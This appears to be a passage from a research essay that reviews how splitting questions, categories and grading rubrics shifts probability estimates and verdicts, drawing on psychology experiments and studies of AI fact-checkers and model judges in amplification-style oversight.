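Suppose the evidence gives a 65% chance that the Manchester user will still be in Singapore after three years. The helper gives that evidence a weight of 0.6 and divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the categories. With two categories, "still there" and "back home", its answer for "still there" is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 50% = 59%. If the judge splits "back home" into coming home because of the job, because of the user's mother, and for any other reason, there are four categories and the answer falls to 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 25% = 49%. If the judge accepts claims above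 50%, the split reverses the verdict, even though the helper's probabilities add up to 100% both times.

The formula also suggests that designers could reduce the effect by asking only two-way questions, such as whether the user will be home within one year and whether they will be home within three. If the evidence gives 10% and 35%, the helper's answers are 26% and 41%. Both answers include the same 20 points from the equal share, so subtracting the first from the second removes them and leaves 15% for a return in the second or third year. This is still below the 25% that the evidence gives, but dividing those two years into smaller periods would not change the total. The method requires w to be the same for every question and the outcomes to fall along a scale, as times do but money, career and family do not.

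The wording of a question can suggest different categories without listing any. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two outcomes, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, although the questions are equivalent. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that people gave higher probabilities after the first kind of question. Their experiments were small, with 42 to 144 participants each.

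Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the experiments in 2024 with 603 Americans. Each participant saw only one kind of wording. The table gives the average answers.

| Event | Wording that suggests two outcomes | Wording that suggests more outcomes | Equal share under the second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% | 26.7% | 14% |
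| Michigan wins a scoring title among seven teams | 27.7% | 25.1% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most out of 30 | 19.8% | 18.0% | 3% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of ten jobs for 100 people | 59.9% | 47.5% | 10% |

All five averages moved in the expected direction, but the difference for IBM was too small to distinguish from chance, and the difference for Michigan was statistically significant in only one of two tests. The weekday question is a useful check because the wording with more outcomes should raise the answer there, and it did. The effects were smaller than the original ones. On the weekday question, the two averages differed by 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in 2003.

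Ding and Feldman found no effect of wording on choices. In the original 2003 experiment, people could take $10 or bet on one company's share price rising the most, and 23% took the bet after the first wording and 11% after the second. In the 2024 experiment, the figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The experiments were not quite the same, because only the 2003 participants had a chance of receiving the money they chose. Still, the failure to replicate is a reason to doubt that every shift in a stated probability leads to a different decision.

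People who know more about the options seem to depend less on the categories. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that grouping had a weaker effect on people with relevant experience when participants divided money or chose between products. But experience doesn't remove the effect. Ding and Feldman cite a 2020 study in which experienced recruiters chose applicants from a wider mix of nationalities when the applications were grouped by nationality, and from a wider mix of universities when they were grouped by university. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same dependence on categories even when people could express their doubts by giving a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure.

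### More detail can lower an estimate

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, showed that unpacking an event can make it seem less likely, contrary to the prediction of support theory. For example, they described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some of their 162 students judged how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third group read the same question with horses in place of tarantulas.

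Across all the descriptions analysed, the average answer was 56.2% without an example and 57.3% with a plausible example like tarantulas, but only 44.6% with an implausible one like horses, even though mentioning horses doesn't logically rule anything out. In two further groups, students memorised a list that included the example before answering the question without it, and their averages stayed at about 55%. So the drop came from putting the unlikely example in the question, not from having it in mind.

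Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support for the parts instead of adding it up, so an unlikely part lowers the average. Earlier work by some of the same researchers even reversed the result, with students giving a higher probability to death from a natural cause than to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". A designer therefore can't tell whether a longer list will raise or lower a helper's answer without knowing what is on the list.

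Splitting can also lower an estimate when people already have all the numbers. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, participants judged an outcome less likely when they read its probability in several parts than when they read the total. The gap was 0.70 standard deviations among about 390 participants. It shrank to 0.23 when a pie chart showed the probabilities, and disappeared when the experimenters set the task as a maths problem. This suggests that a program that adds up the parts before anyone reads them could prevent the error, though it would not correct probabilities that were already too high or too low.

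### When splitting makes estimates more accurate

The changes in people's answers in the experiments so far may be improvements. Someone who has no idea how many nappies a country uses each year can often make a much better estimate by splitting the number into babies and nappies per baby. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 people questions of this sort, either whole or in parts. Splitting the questions led to better estimates, especially when people knew little about the answer.

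MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting a question improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme and uncertain number. They reanalysed two earlier studies, in which splitting helped on nine such problems but not on six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made the other estimates less accurate.

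This follows from how errors combine. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, while each of three quantities that multiply to give the answer is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the three errors are independent, they tend to partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, which is much better than the direct guess. But if people can already guess the total to within a factor of 2, splitting it into three quantities that are each wrong by a factor of 1.7 gives an error of 1.7^√3, or about 2.5, which is worse. Splitting also helps less if the errors are all in the same direction, because they don't cancel. In the first example, the product would then be wrong by a factor of 8, only slightly better than the direct guess.

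These results favour splitting hard questions, as amplification does, as long as helpers know the parts better than the whole. Salary after tax is probably one such part. The studies provide less evidence on whether two ways of splitting a question agree, because they mainly compared a split with a direct guess. Their questions also had a correct number and an exact rule for combining the parts, unlike the job offer example.

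### How framing changes the combining rule

How a judgment is framed can also affect which combining rule people think is fair. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, gave 260 participants a case in which voting on the parts and voting on the whole lead to opposite verdicts. Of seven evaluators who had assessed an employee, four thought the employee was competent and four thought the employee was motivated, but only two thought both. Participants read an argument for each procedure, rated both arguments, and decided whether the employee was "competent and motivated".

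After two short unrelated tasks, the same participants saw the same table with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the original words. In the positive version, 61% relied on the votes on the parts to conclude that the employee was competent and motivated. In the negative version, 45% used that rule to conclude that the employee was incompetent and unmotivated. The majority preference therefore shifted to the other rule when relying on the parts would have led to blame.

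A second experiment with 244 new participants used "or" instead of "and". Three of seven evaluators accepted each quality and five accepted at least one, so this time the vote on the whole led to a yes. 57% of participants followed that vote in the positive version and 44% in the negative version. The shift between versions was 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 13 in the second, so at least 16% and 13% of participants changed their rule.

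However, the two versions describe different employees, since four evaluators call one competent and four call the other incompetent. Someone might reasonably want more agreement before condemning a person than before praising one. Bonnefon considers a similar explanation, in which positive wording makes people worry about wrongly excluding someone and negative wording makes them worry about wrongly including someone. They then choose the rule that makes the mistake they are worried about less likely. Bonnefon could not tell whether participants did this deliberately. If they did it automatically, whoever writes the question could steer them towards a rule, and so towards a verdict.

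In an earlier experiment by Bonnefon (2007), two groups read identical judgments about whether a person was young and trilingual, but a yes meant a job nobody wanted in one group and a job many people wanted in the other. The first group clearly preferred voting on the whole question, which led to a no, while the second was roughly indifferent between the two rules. In amplification, a judge who knows that a yes will send the Manchester user abroad might likewise choose a different rule from one who sees only the findings.

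### Judges who see more than one version

Most people in these experiments worked alone and saw one version of the question. An amplified judge could ask for several versions and compare them, so the most informative experiments about amplification are those in which the same people answered related questions.

Bonnefon's participants could have noticed that the two tables had the same structure, but many still changed their rule. Bonnefon expected people who enjoy hard thinking, or who care a lot about equal treatment, to resist the effect, but found almost no relationship with either trait. However, the positive version always came first, and nobody told participants that their two answers might conflict or invited them to change the first one.

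In Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, 115 people at Stanford each judged every option. They were told that a student had taken a certain course and definitely majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and they gave a probability for each major. Only seven gave totals of 100% or less, even though the instructions had pointed out that a 35% chance of one major leaves 65% for the rest. But the experimenters had mixed up the questions and changed the students' names from one major to the next, so that participants would not feel obliged to make their answers add up.

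The totals were higher for courses like statistics, which suited all four majors, than for courses like modern physics, which suited none. Koehler and colleagues explain that strong evidence for one option makes people examine the alternatives less closely. This matters for amplification because a large tree will collect more evidence about every option. If a hundred helpers find good reasons for the user to stay in Singapore and equally good reasons to come home, separate judges may become more confident in both options.

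Another theory is more encouraging. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, people estimate a probability by bringing a limited number of cases to mind and then moving the result towards the middle of the scale, because a few cases are weak evidence. If N is the number of cases, α is the strength of the pull towards the middle and M is the number of outcomes that cover every possibility, the separate judgments exceed 100% by

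(M − 2) × α / (N + 2α).

With two outcomes there is no excess, which matches what Redelmeier and colleagues found. With α = 1 and eight cases, four outcomes give an excess of 2 × 1/10, or 20 percentage points. With 98 cases, the excess is only two points. On this theory, people's underlying beliefs are consistent but are revealed through a noisy process, so an amplified judge who considers enough cases will approach a single answer.

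The model doesn't fit the physicians in Tel Aviv well. Their probabilities for the four outcomes added up to 164% on average. With α = 1, each physician would have thought of only about one case, which seems too few for experts. But the average came from just 52 people and was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194%.

In *Dissecting Bayes*, participants could see all the evidence, a sample of 5 or 30 points, so they did not need to search their memories. They estimated the probability of each of two separate regions and of the two combined. Many participants, though not all, were still inconsistent, because their estimates for the separate regions added up to more than their estimate for the two combined.

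None of these experiments gave people two complete splits, showed them that the results conflicted and asked them to settle on one answer. Redelmeier and colleagues go part of the way by recommending that people unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. A doctor making a diagnosis can do this by replacing "none of the above" with named diseases. But someone judging the job offer would first have to decide whether "family" is as detailed as "money", or whether the user's mother, the sister next door and old friends in Manchester should each have their own question.

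## Whether the dependence remains when AI models split, answer or judge

Ought never compared different ways of splitting the same claim, but language models make that comparison easy. A researcher can have one model split the same text in seven ways, have another judge all the pieces, and check whether the verdict changes with the split. Since 2024, several groups have run such comparisons, mostly on fact-checking and grading answers.

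### Early tests by EleutherAI and Ought

The first experiments tested only whether splitting helped. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, nested sums such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. GPT-3 got 66% of the simplest sums right when it wrote out each step, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17% and 1.6%. A single wrong step often made the final answer wrong. On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 had to work out which calculations it needed, and it did little better than guessing even after seeing worked solutions.

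Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought (2023) came closer to comparing splits in *Iterated Decomposition*. They built programs that answer questions about research papers by calling a language model many times. They started with a simple split, looked for the step that failed, and revised it.

One program used two ways of splitting the question of whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The first was to list the groups in the trial, ask whether any looked like a placebo group, and ask whether participants could have told which group they were in. The second was to ask what each paragraph of the paper indicated about a placebo and then combine the answers. Whenever the first split identified a likely placebo group, the model also answered that participants might have been able to tell their group, so the verdict was "unclear". The second split usually led to a yes or no. Accuracy on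 48 trials rose from 71% to 98%, almost entirely because of the split by paragraph.

So two sensible splits gave different verdicts on the same papers. Reppert and colleagues could tell which to trust because, unlike the person judging the Manchester job offer, they always had the correct answers.

### The same text under several splits

Many automatic fact-checkers break a text into small claims, check each against a source and combine the results. One of them, FActScore, scores a text by the percentage of its claims that the source supports. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) computed this score for biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. They split the same biographies in seven ways, five of which appear in the table.

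| Split | Claims per biography | Average score, 12 models | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible facts | 43.5 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 32.4 | 31.1 |
| FActScore's instructions | 32.6 | 35.3 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 35.2 | 34.1 |
| FActScore's instructions, fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3 | 54.9 | 52.2 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Broader facts | 20.2 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 34.0 | 31.8 |
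| Grammar parser | 33.2 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 21.7 | 23.3 |

The average score ranges from 24.1% to 35.3%, but most of this range comes from one bad method, the grammar parser. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil", and about 14% of its claims did not follow from the sentence it was splitting. Without it, the averages range from 33.0% to 35.3%.

The way answers are split also changes how models rank. GPT-4 scores higher than ChatGPT under every split except the parser's. The two versions of Vicuna, a smaller model, swap ranks when the splitting model sees fewer worked examples. Their scores differ by about one point in each case, so the reversal could be chance, but someone using this table to choose the more accurate model would choose differently depending on the split.

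Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. This correction puts Vicuna 13B ahead of Vicuna 7B under all seven splits, as an optimist about amplification would hope. But it also makes the ranking of Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 13B depend on the split. Alpaca 13B led under all seven splits before the correction, but afterward it leads under three and trails under four.

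These scores don't show which split is best, because nobody knows the true percentage for each biography. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) used texts that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. It compared three splits with no split at all, and used different models, called verifiers, to check the claims. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%.

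| Texts | Verifier | No split | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 382 claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| 382 claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| 184 answers by ChatGPT | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| 184 answers by ChatGPT | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

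For the Wikipedia claims, the FActScore split was the best with AlignScore and the worst with MiniCheck. A designer therefore can't pick the best split without knowing which verifier will answer the subquestions. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) builds on a similar finding by training the claim-splitting model to suit a particular verifier.

Hu and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off. Small claims are easier to check, but each one adds a chance of a bad split or a misleading search result. If A is the verifier's accuracy on the whole text, A′ its accuracy on the pieces, e the error rate from one search and E the combined error rate from splitting and all the searches, splitting helps only if

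A′ × (1 − E) > A × (1 − e).

Suppose e is 5% and E is 25%. A weak verifier that scores 60% on whole texts and 85% on pieces rises from 57% to 64% overall. A strong verifier that scores 85% on whole texts and 92% on pieces falls from 81% to 69% overall.

To test this, they told a model to divide each text into a specified number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.94 with no split to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 with no split to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

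The splits also failed in different ways. Given a paragraph about a Russian fighter jet, the VeriScore method dropped a sentence about what the jet's success would depend on. The FActScore method kept the sentence but produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which is hard to check without knowing what the factor affects.

Hu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to look for such errors and revise the splits. On the ChatGPT answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this raised the accuracy of the FActScore split from 57.9% to 67.0% and that of the VeriScore split from 67.3% to 68.3%, shrinking the gap between them from 9.4 points to 1.4. The gap also shrank on longer answers from Bing Chat, from 4.3 points to 1.5, but stayed at about 1.3 on political claims. This is the best evidence from fact-checking that splits converge when someone looks for their mistakes,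 but it is incomplete because two splits that are each right about two-thirds of the time can still disagree on many texts.

*VetScore* (2026) gives another reason for optimism. It reports mostly minor problems in the splits of 11 out of 120 passages about veterinary medicine. Correcting these splits by hand changed the scores of the 11 passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. But the corrections only repaired one method's mistakes, and a different method might have split the other 109 passages differently without making any mistakes.

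### What else changes along with the split

Changing how a claim is split usually changes the evidence too, because the fact-checker searches separately for each subclaim. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved accuracy only when each subclaim came with evidence chosen for it. When the verifier saw the same evidence for every subclaim, splitting didn't reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. Some of the apparent effect of splitting may therefore come from the search. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) avoids some of this problem by comparing two ways of splitting with the same model and settings. One applies the same six questions (who, what, when, where, why and how) to every claim, while the other finds as many facts as the claim contains. The six-question method breaks short claims into pieces too vague to check.

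The combining rule matters as well. Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight, and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. If three claims score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the harmonic mean is

3 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.2) ≈ 0.42,

so they would reject the text. An ordinary average gives 0.67 and would accept it.

Splits also vary by chance. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that two runs of the same scoring method produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. Any comparison of different splits therefore needs to repeat each one, as would a human version of Ought's study. Changing the evidence had a larger effect. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article lowered scores for methods that produce long answers by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

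### How a more detailed rubric reverses a ranking

Unlike checking a biography against sources, judging whether an answer is helpful requires a definition of "helpful". Developers increasingly define it with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a model judge applies to each answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how they also use the scores as rewards in training. A rubric splits the question "How good is this answer?" into criteria, and designers can make the split coarse or fine. *RubricRAG* (2026), for example, compares 5 broad criteria for medical answers with 37 narrower ones and with criteria written for each question.

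*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, noting that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. With some changes to the paper's criteria, this example shows how splitting a criterion can reverse a ranking.

Suppose a coarse rubric has three criteria, each worth a third of the score: the answer gives useful detail, picks one option, and has at most 12 words. Answer A meets only the first and scores 33%. Answer B meets the other two and scores 67%, so B wins.

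Suppose a designer makes the rubric more precise by splitting "gives useful detail" into three criteria: names two options, mentions the cost, and compares the speeds. The rubric now has five criteria, each worth a fifth of the score.

| Criterion | A | B | Weight in the coarse rubric | Weight in the fine rubric | Fine rubric with the original balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two options | Yes | No | 1/3 for all three details together | 1/5 | 1/9 |
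| Mentions the cost | Yes | No | | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| Compares the speeds | Yes | No | | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| Picks one option | No | Yes | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Has at most 12 words | No | Yes | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Score of A | | | 33% | 60% | 33% |
| Score of B | | | 67% | 40% | 67% |

A now wins, although neither answer has changed and the judge has made no mistake. Splitting the criterion raised the total weight of detail from 1/3 to 3/5. The designer can undo this by giving each new criterion a weight of 1/9, as in the last column, but that assumes 1/3 was the right weight for detail. A student running late probably wants B, while one planning a year of commuting probably wants A. A model trained on the coarse rubric will learn to give short recommendations, and one trained on the fine rubric will learn to list options.

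Support theory predicts a similar effect in people, who tend to give separately named parts more weight than the whole. In the rubric, however, the extra weight comes from the scoring formula and would appear even if the judge's answers were perfectly consistent.

In an example from Pan and colleagues, answers A and B each meet a different two of four criteria. If the criteria that A meets are worth 0.35 each and the others 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin. Both sets of weights are compatible with a rubric that lists these four criteria but doesn't say how to weigh them.

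### What model judges do when the criteria conflict

To see what models do in such cases, Pan and colleagues told judges which response was better on each of five criteria. The instructions allowed a judge to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on something, the judge had to call the result undetermined. The instructions banned inventing weights or counting criteria.

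Six small and medium-sized models, none of which reasoned step by step before answering, correctly handled all 2,855 cases that had no conflict. But they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases that had one, depending on the model. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the two responses. All 577 choices that stayed the same went to the response that was better on more criteria.

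Because of that habit, the way criteria are split can determine which option wins. In the campus example, a judge who counts criteria will prefer B by two to one under the coarse rubric and A by three to two under the fine one, because splitting one criterion into three in effect gives it two extra votes.

Many verdicts would stay the same whatever the weights, though. Pan and colleagues also analysed 30,425 comparisons in which people had rated two responses on four criteria and then named an overall winner. In 78% of them, one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so no set of positive weights could reverse the result. These results disagreed with the person's overall choice in only 0.9% of the cases that had a clear winner. Pan and colleagues could decide another 756 comparisons by also accepting results that held for every set of weights between 20% and 40%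 per criterion, but the error rate among these was 3.9%.

The 78% figure may be too optimistic. Someone who likes a response overall may rate it highly on every criterion, a tendency called the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to have judges consider one criterion at a time. A different list of criteria could also have revealed conflicts that these four did not.

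### Rewording the instructions

Changing the numbers on a scale can alter a model's verdict even when the descriptions stay the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests this by reversing the numbering, so that, for example, 1 rather than 5 means "excellent", and then converting the scores back. If a judge followed the descriptions, its converted scores would agree with its earlier scores as closely as two runs with the original numbering agree with each other. Across 35 combinations of judge and test set, no judge was completely unaffected by the change.

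Breaking a rubric into a list of separate points can also slightly lower agreement between model judges. In Han and Kim (2026), *Agreement Without Alignment*, five model judges scored news summaries and medical conversations with the original rubrics and with the same rubrics presented as lists. Agreement between the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance), fell from 0.58 to 0.56 for the summaries and from 0.38 to 0.36 for the conversations.

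Some changes of wording should change the verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a standard rubric, under which the judge picks the better response, and a strict one, under which the judge rejects any response with a material error. A judge who prefers a rich answer with one material error under the standard rubric and a dull, correct answer under the strict one may be following both rubrics correctly. Researchers therefore have to establish that two wordings mean the same thing before they treat a change of verdict as an error.

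Stability can also be a fault. A judge that ignores its instructions will give the same verdict under every rubric, so consistency alone is weak evidence of good judgment. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion, so that a judge that had approved an answer should now reject it. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Another model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been flawed, but a manual check makes it unlikely that this explains most of the failures.

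### Whether stronger models depend less on the split

Stronger models follow a stated rule much better. When Pan and colleagues let three models reason before answering, the models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments with a conflict. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, never named a winner in 400 judgments with a conflict when the instructions told it not to, even though it had to work out from the responses themselves which was better on each criterion.

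When the instructions left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the same 400 judgments. In 119 of those, it didn't state the assumption that led to its choice. No judge, however capable, can work out how much the designer cares about brevity if the designer never decided, so this kind of dependence will remain unless the judge asks, reports a tie or explains what it assumed.

The evidence from fact-checking is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the choice of split affected accuracy more with the better verifier. On the Wikipedia claims, accuracy varied across the four conditions by 4.7 points with AlignScore and 8.9 with MiniCheck. On the ChatGPT answers, it varied by 2.7 points with MiniCheck and 9.4 with GPT-4o-mini. This may be partly because AlignScore was barely better than guessing, so a bad split could not lower its accuracy much. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced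 the verifier of that name, reports almost no change in accuracy when GPT-4 checked split claims instead of whole ones. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

Newer models can still benefit from splitting when the material is long. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) compares judges that look for errors in a whole research report, or in a whole record of an AI agent's work, with judges that examine one part at a time. Every model tested detected errors better when it examined the parts separately. Adding a rubric also helped when the judges assessed the reports, by as much as 33.7 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A strong judge gains little from splitting a single Wikipedia sentence, but it may miss errors in a long report that it reads only once.

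The right level of detail in a rubric also depends on the judge. The survey of rubric-guided training describes models that learned to write rubrics for a judge to apply. Models that wrote for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters produced more precise criteria, and led to better final models, than those that wrote for judges with up to 32 billion parameters, which could apply vague criteria. A developer who switches to a stronger judge may therefore need to revise the rubric too, and the new rubric may favour different answers.

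### Whether agreement is a sign of accuracy

When several splits lead to the same verdict, their agreement is stronger evidence if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two splits each lead to the right answer 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, they agree every time but are right only 80% of the time, so their more consistent agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

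Han and Kim tested whether greater agreement brings greater accuracy. Their five judges were models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The researchers identified the parts of each rubric that the judges disagreed on most and had a model rewrite them more clearly, without looking at any human ratings. For the news summaries, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting other parts of the rubric in the same way had much less effect, so the improvement came from clarifying the disputed parts.

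But the judges' scores came no closer to those of human experts. The correlation between the two changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and everyday chats, the rewriting had no clear effect on how well the judges agreed with each other or with people. The experiment shows that developers can make a panel more unanimous without making it better at predicting what people think. It doesn't prove that the judges became consistently wrong, since the experts' ratings are also imperfect.

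Models from different companies may share errors because they learned from similar text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests cheaper alternatives to language models and describes them in its subtitle as "Wrong in the Same Places". Agreement between splits is more informative when the people or models behind them differ, and when someone has checked a sample of the unanimous verdicts against known answers.

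### What the results leave open about people

Results from models could underestimate how much human judges would disagree. In Wanner and colleagues' study, the same OpenAI model produced or edited the claims for all seven splits. Two had different instructions but the same worked examples, and gave identical claims for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Seven people with different careers and families would probably vary more, especially on a question like the job offer.

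Tests on AI models could also overstate how much human judgments depend on the way questions are framed and split. A person who understands that 1 now means "excellent" might have little trouble with a reversed scale, and a person with time to think might notice that three criteria on a rubric are the same. Fact-checking programs also make search errors unrelated to judgment. We therefore can't use accuracy on biographies to estimate how often two careful people would reverse their advice about moving to Singapore.

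The results apply more directly when models do the work in an amplification tree, because developers would face the same problems of missing context, shared errors and unstated weights. But the person at the top still has to decide what to do with the subanswers, and only an experiment with people can measure how they react.

Pan and colleagues' analysis of human ratings is a small step in that direction. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compared each pair of responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues used a fixed rule to predict one person's overall preference from ratings on the three criteria. In 2,707 comparisons, the prediction was wrong 0.6% of the time when they used that person's own ratings and 28.8% of the time when they used the average ratings of the other three. Using a single other rater's ratings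 produced about as many errors, so averaging was not the cause. Changing only who answered the subquestions, with the same criteria and combining rule, reversed more than a quarter of the verdicts.
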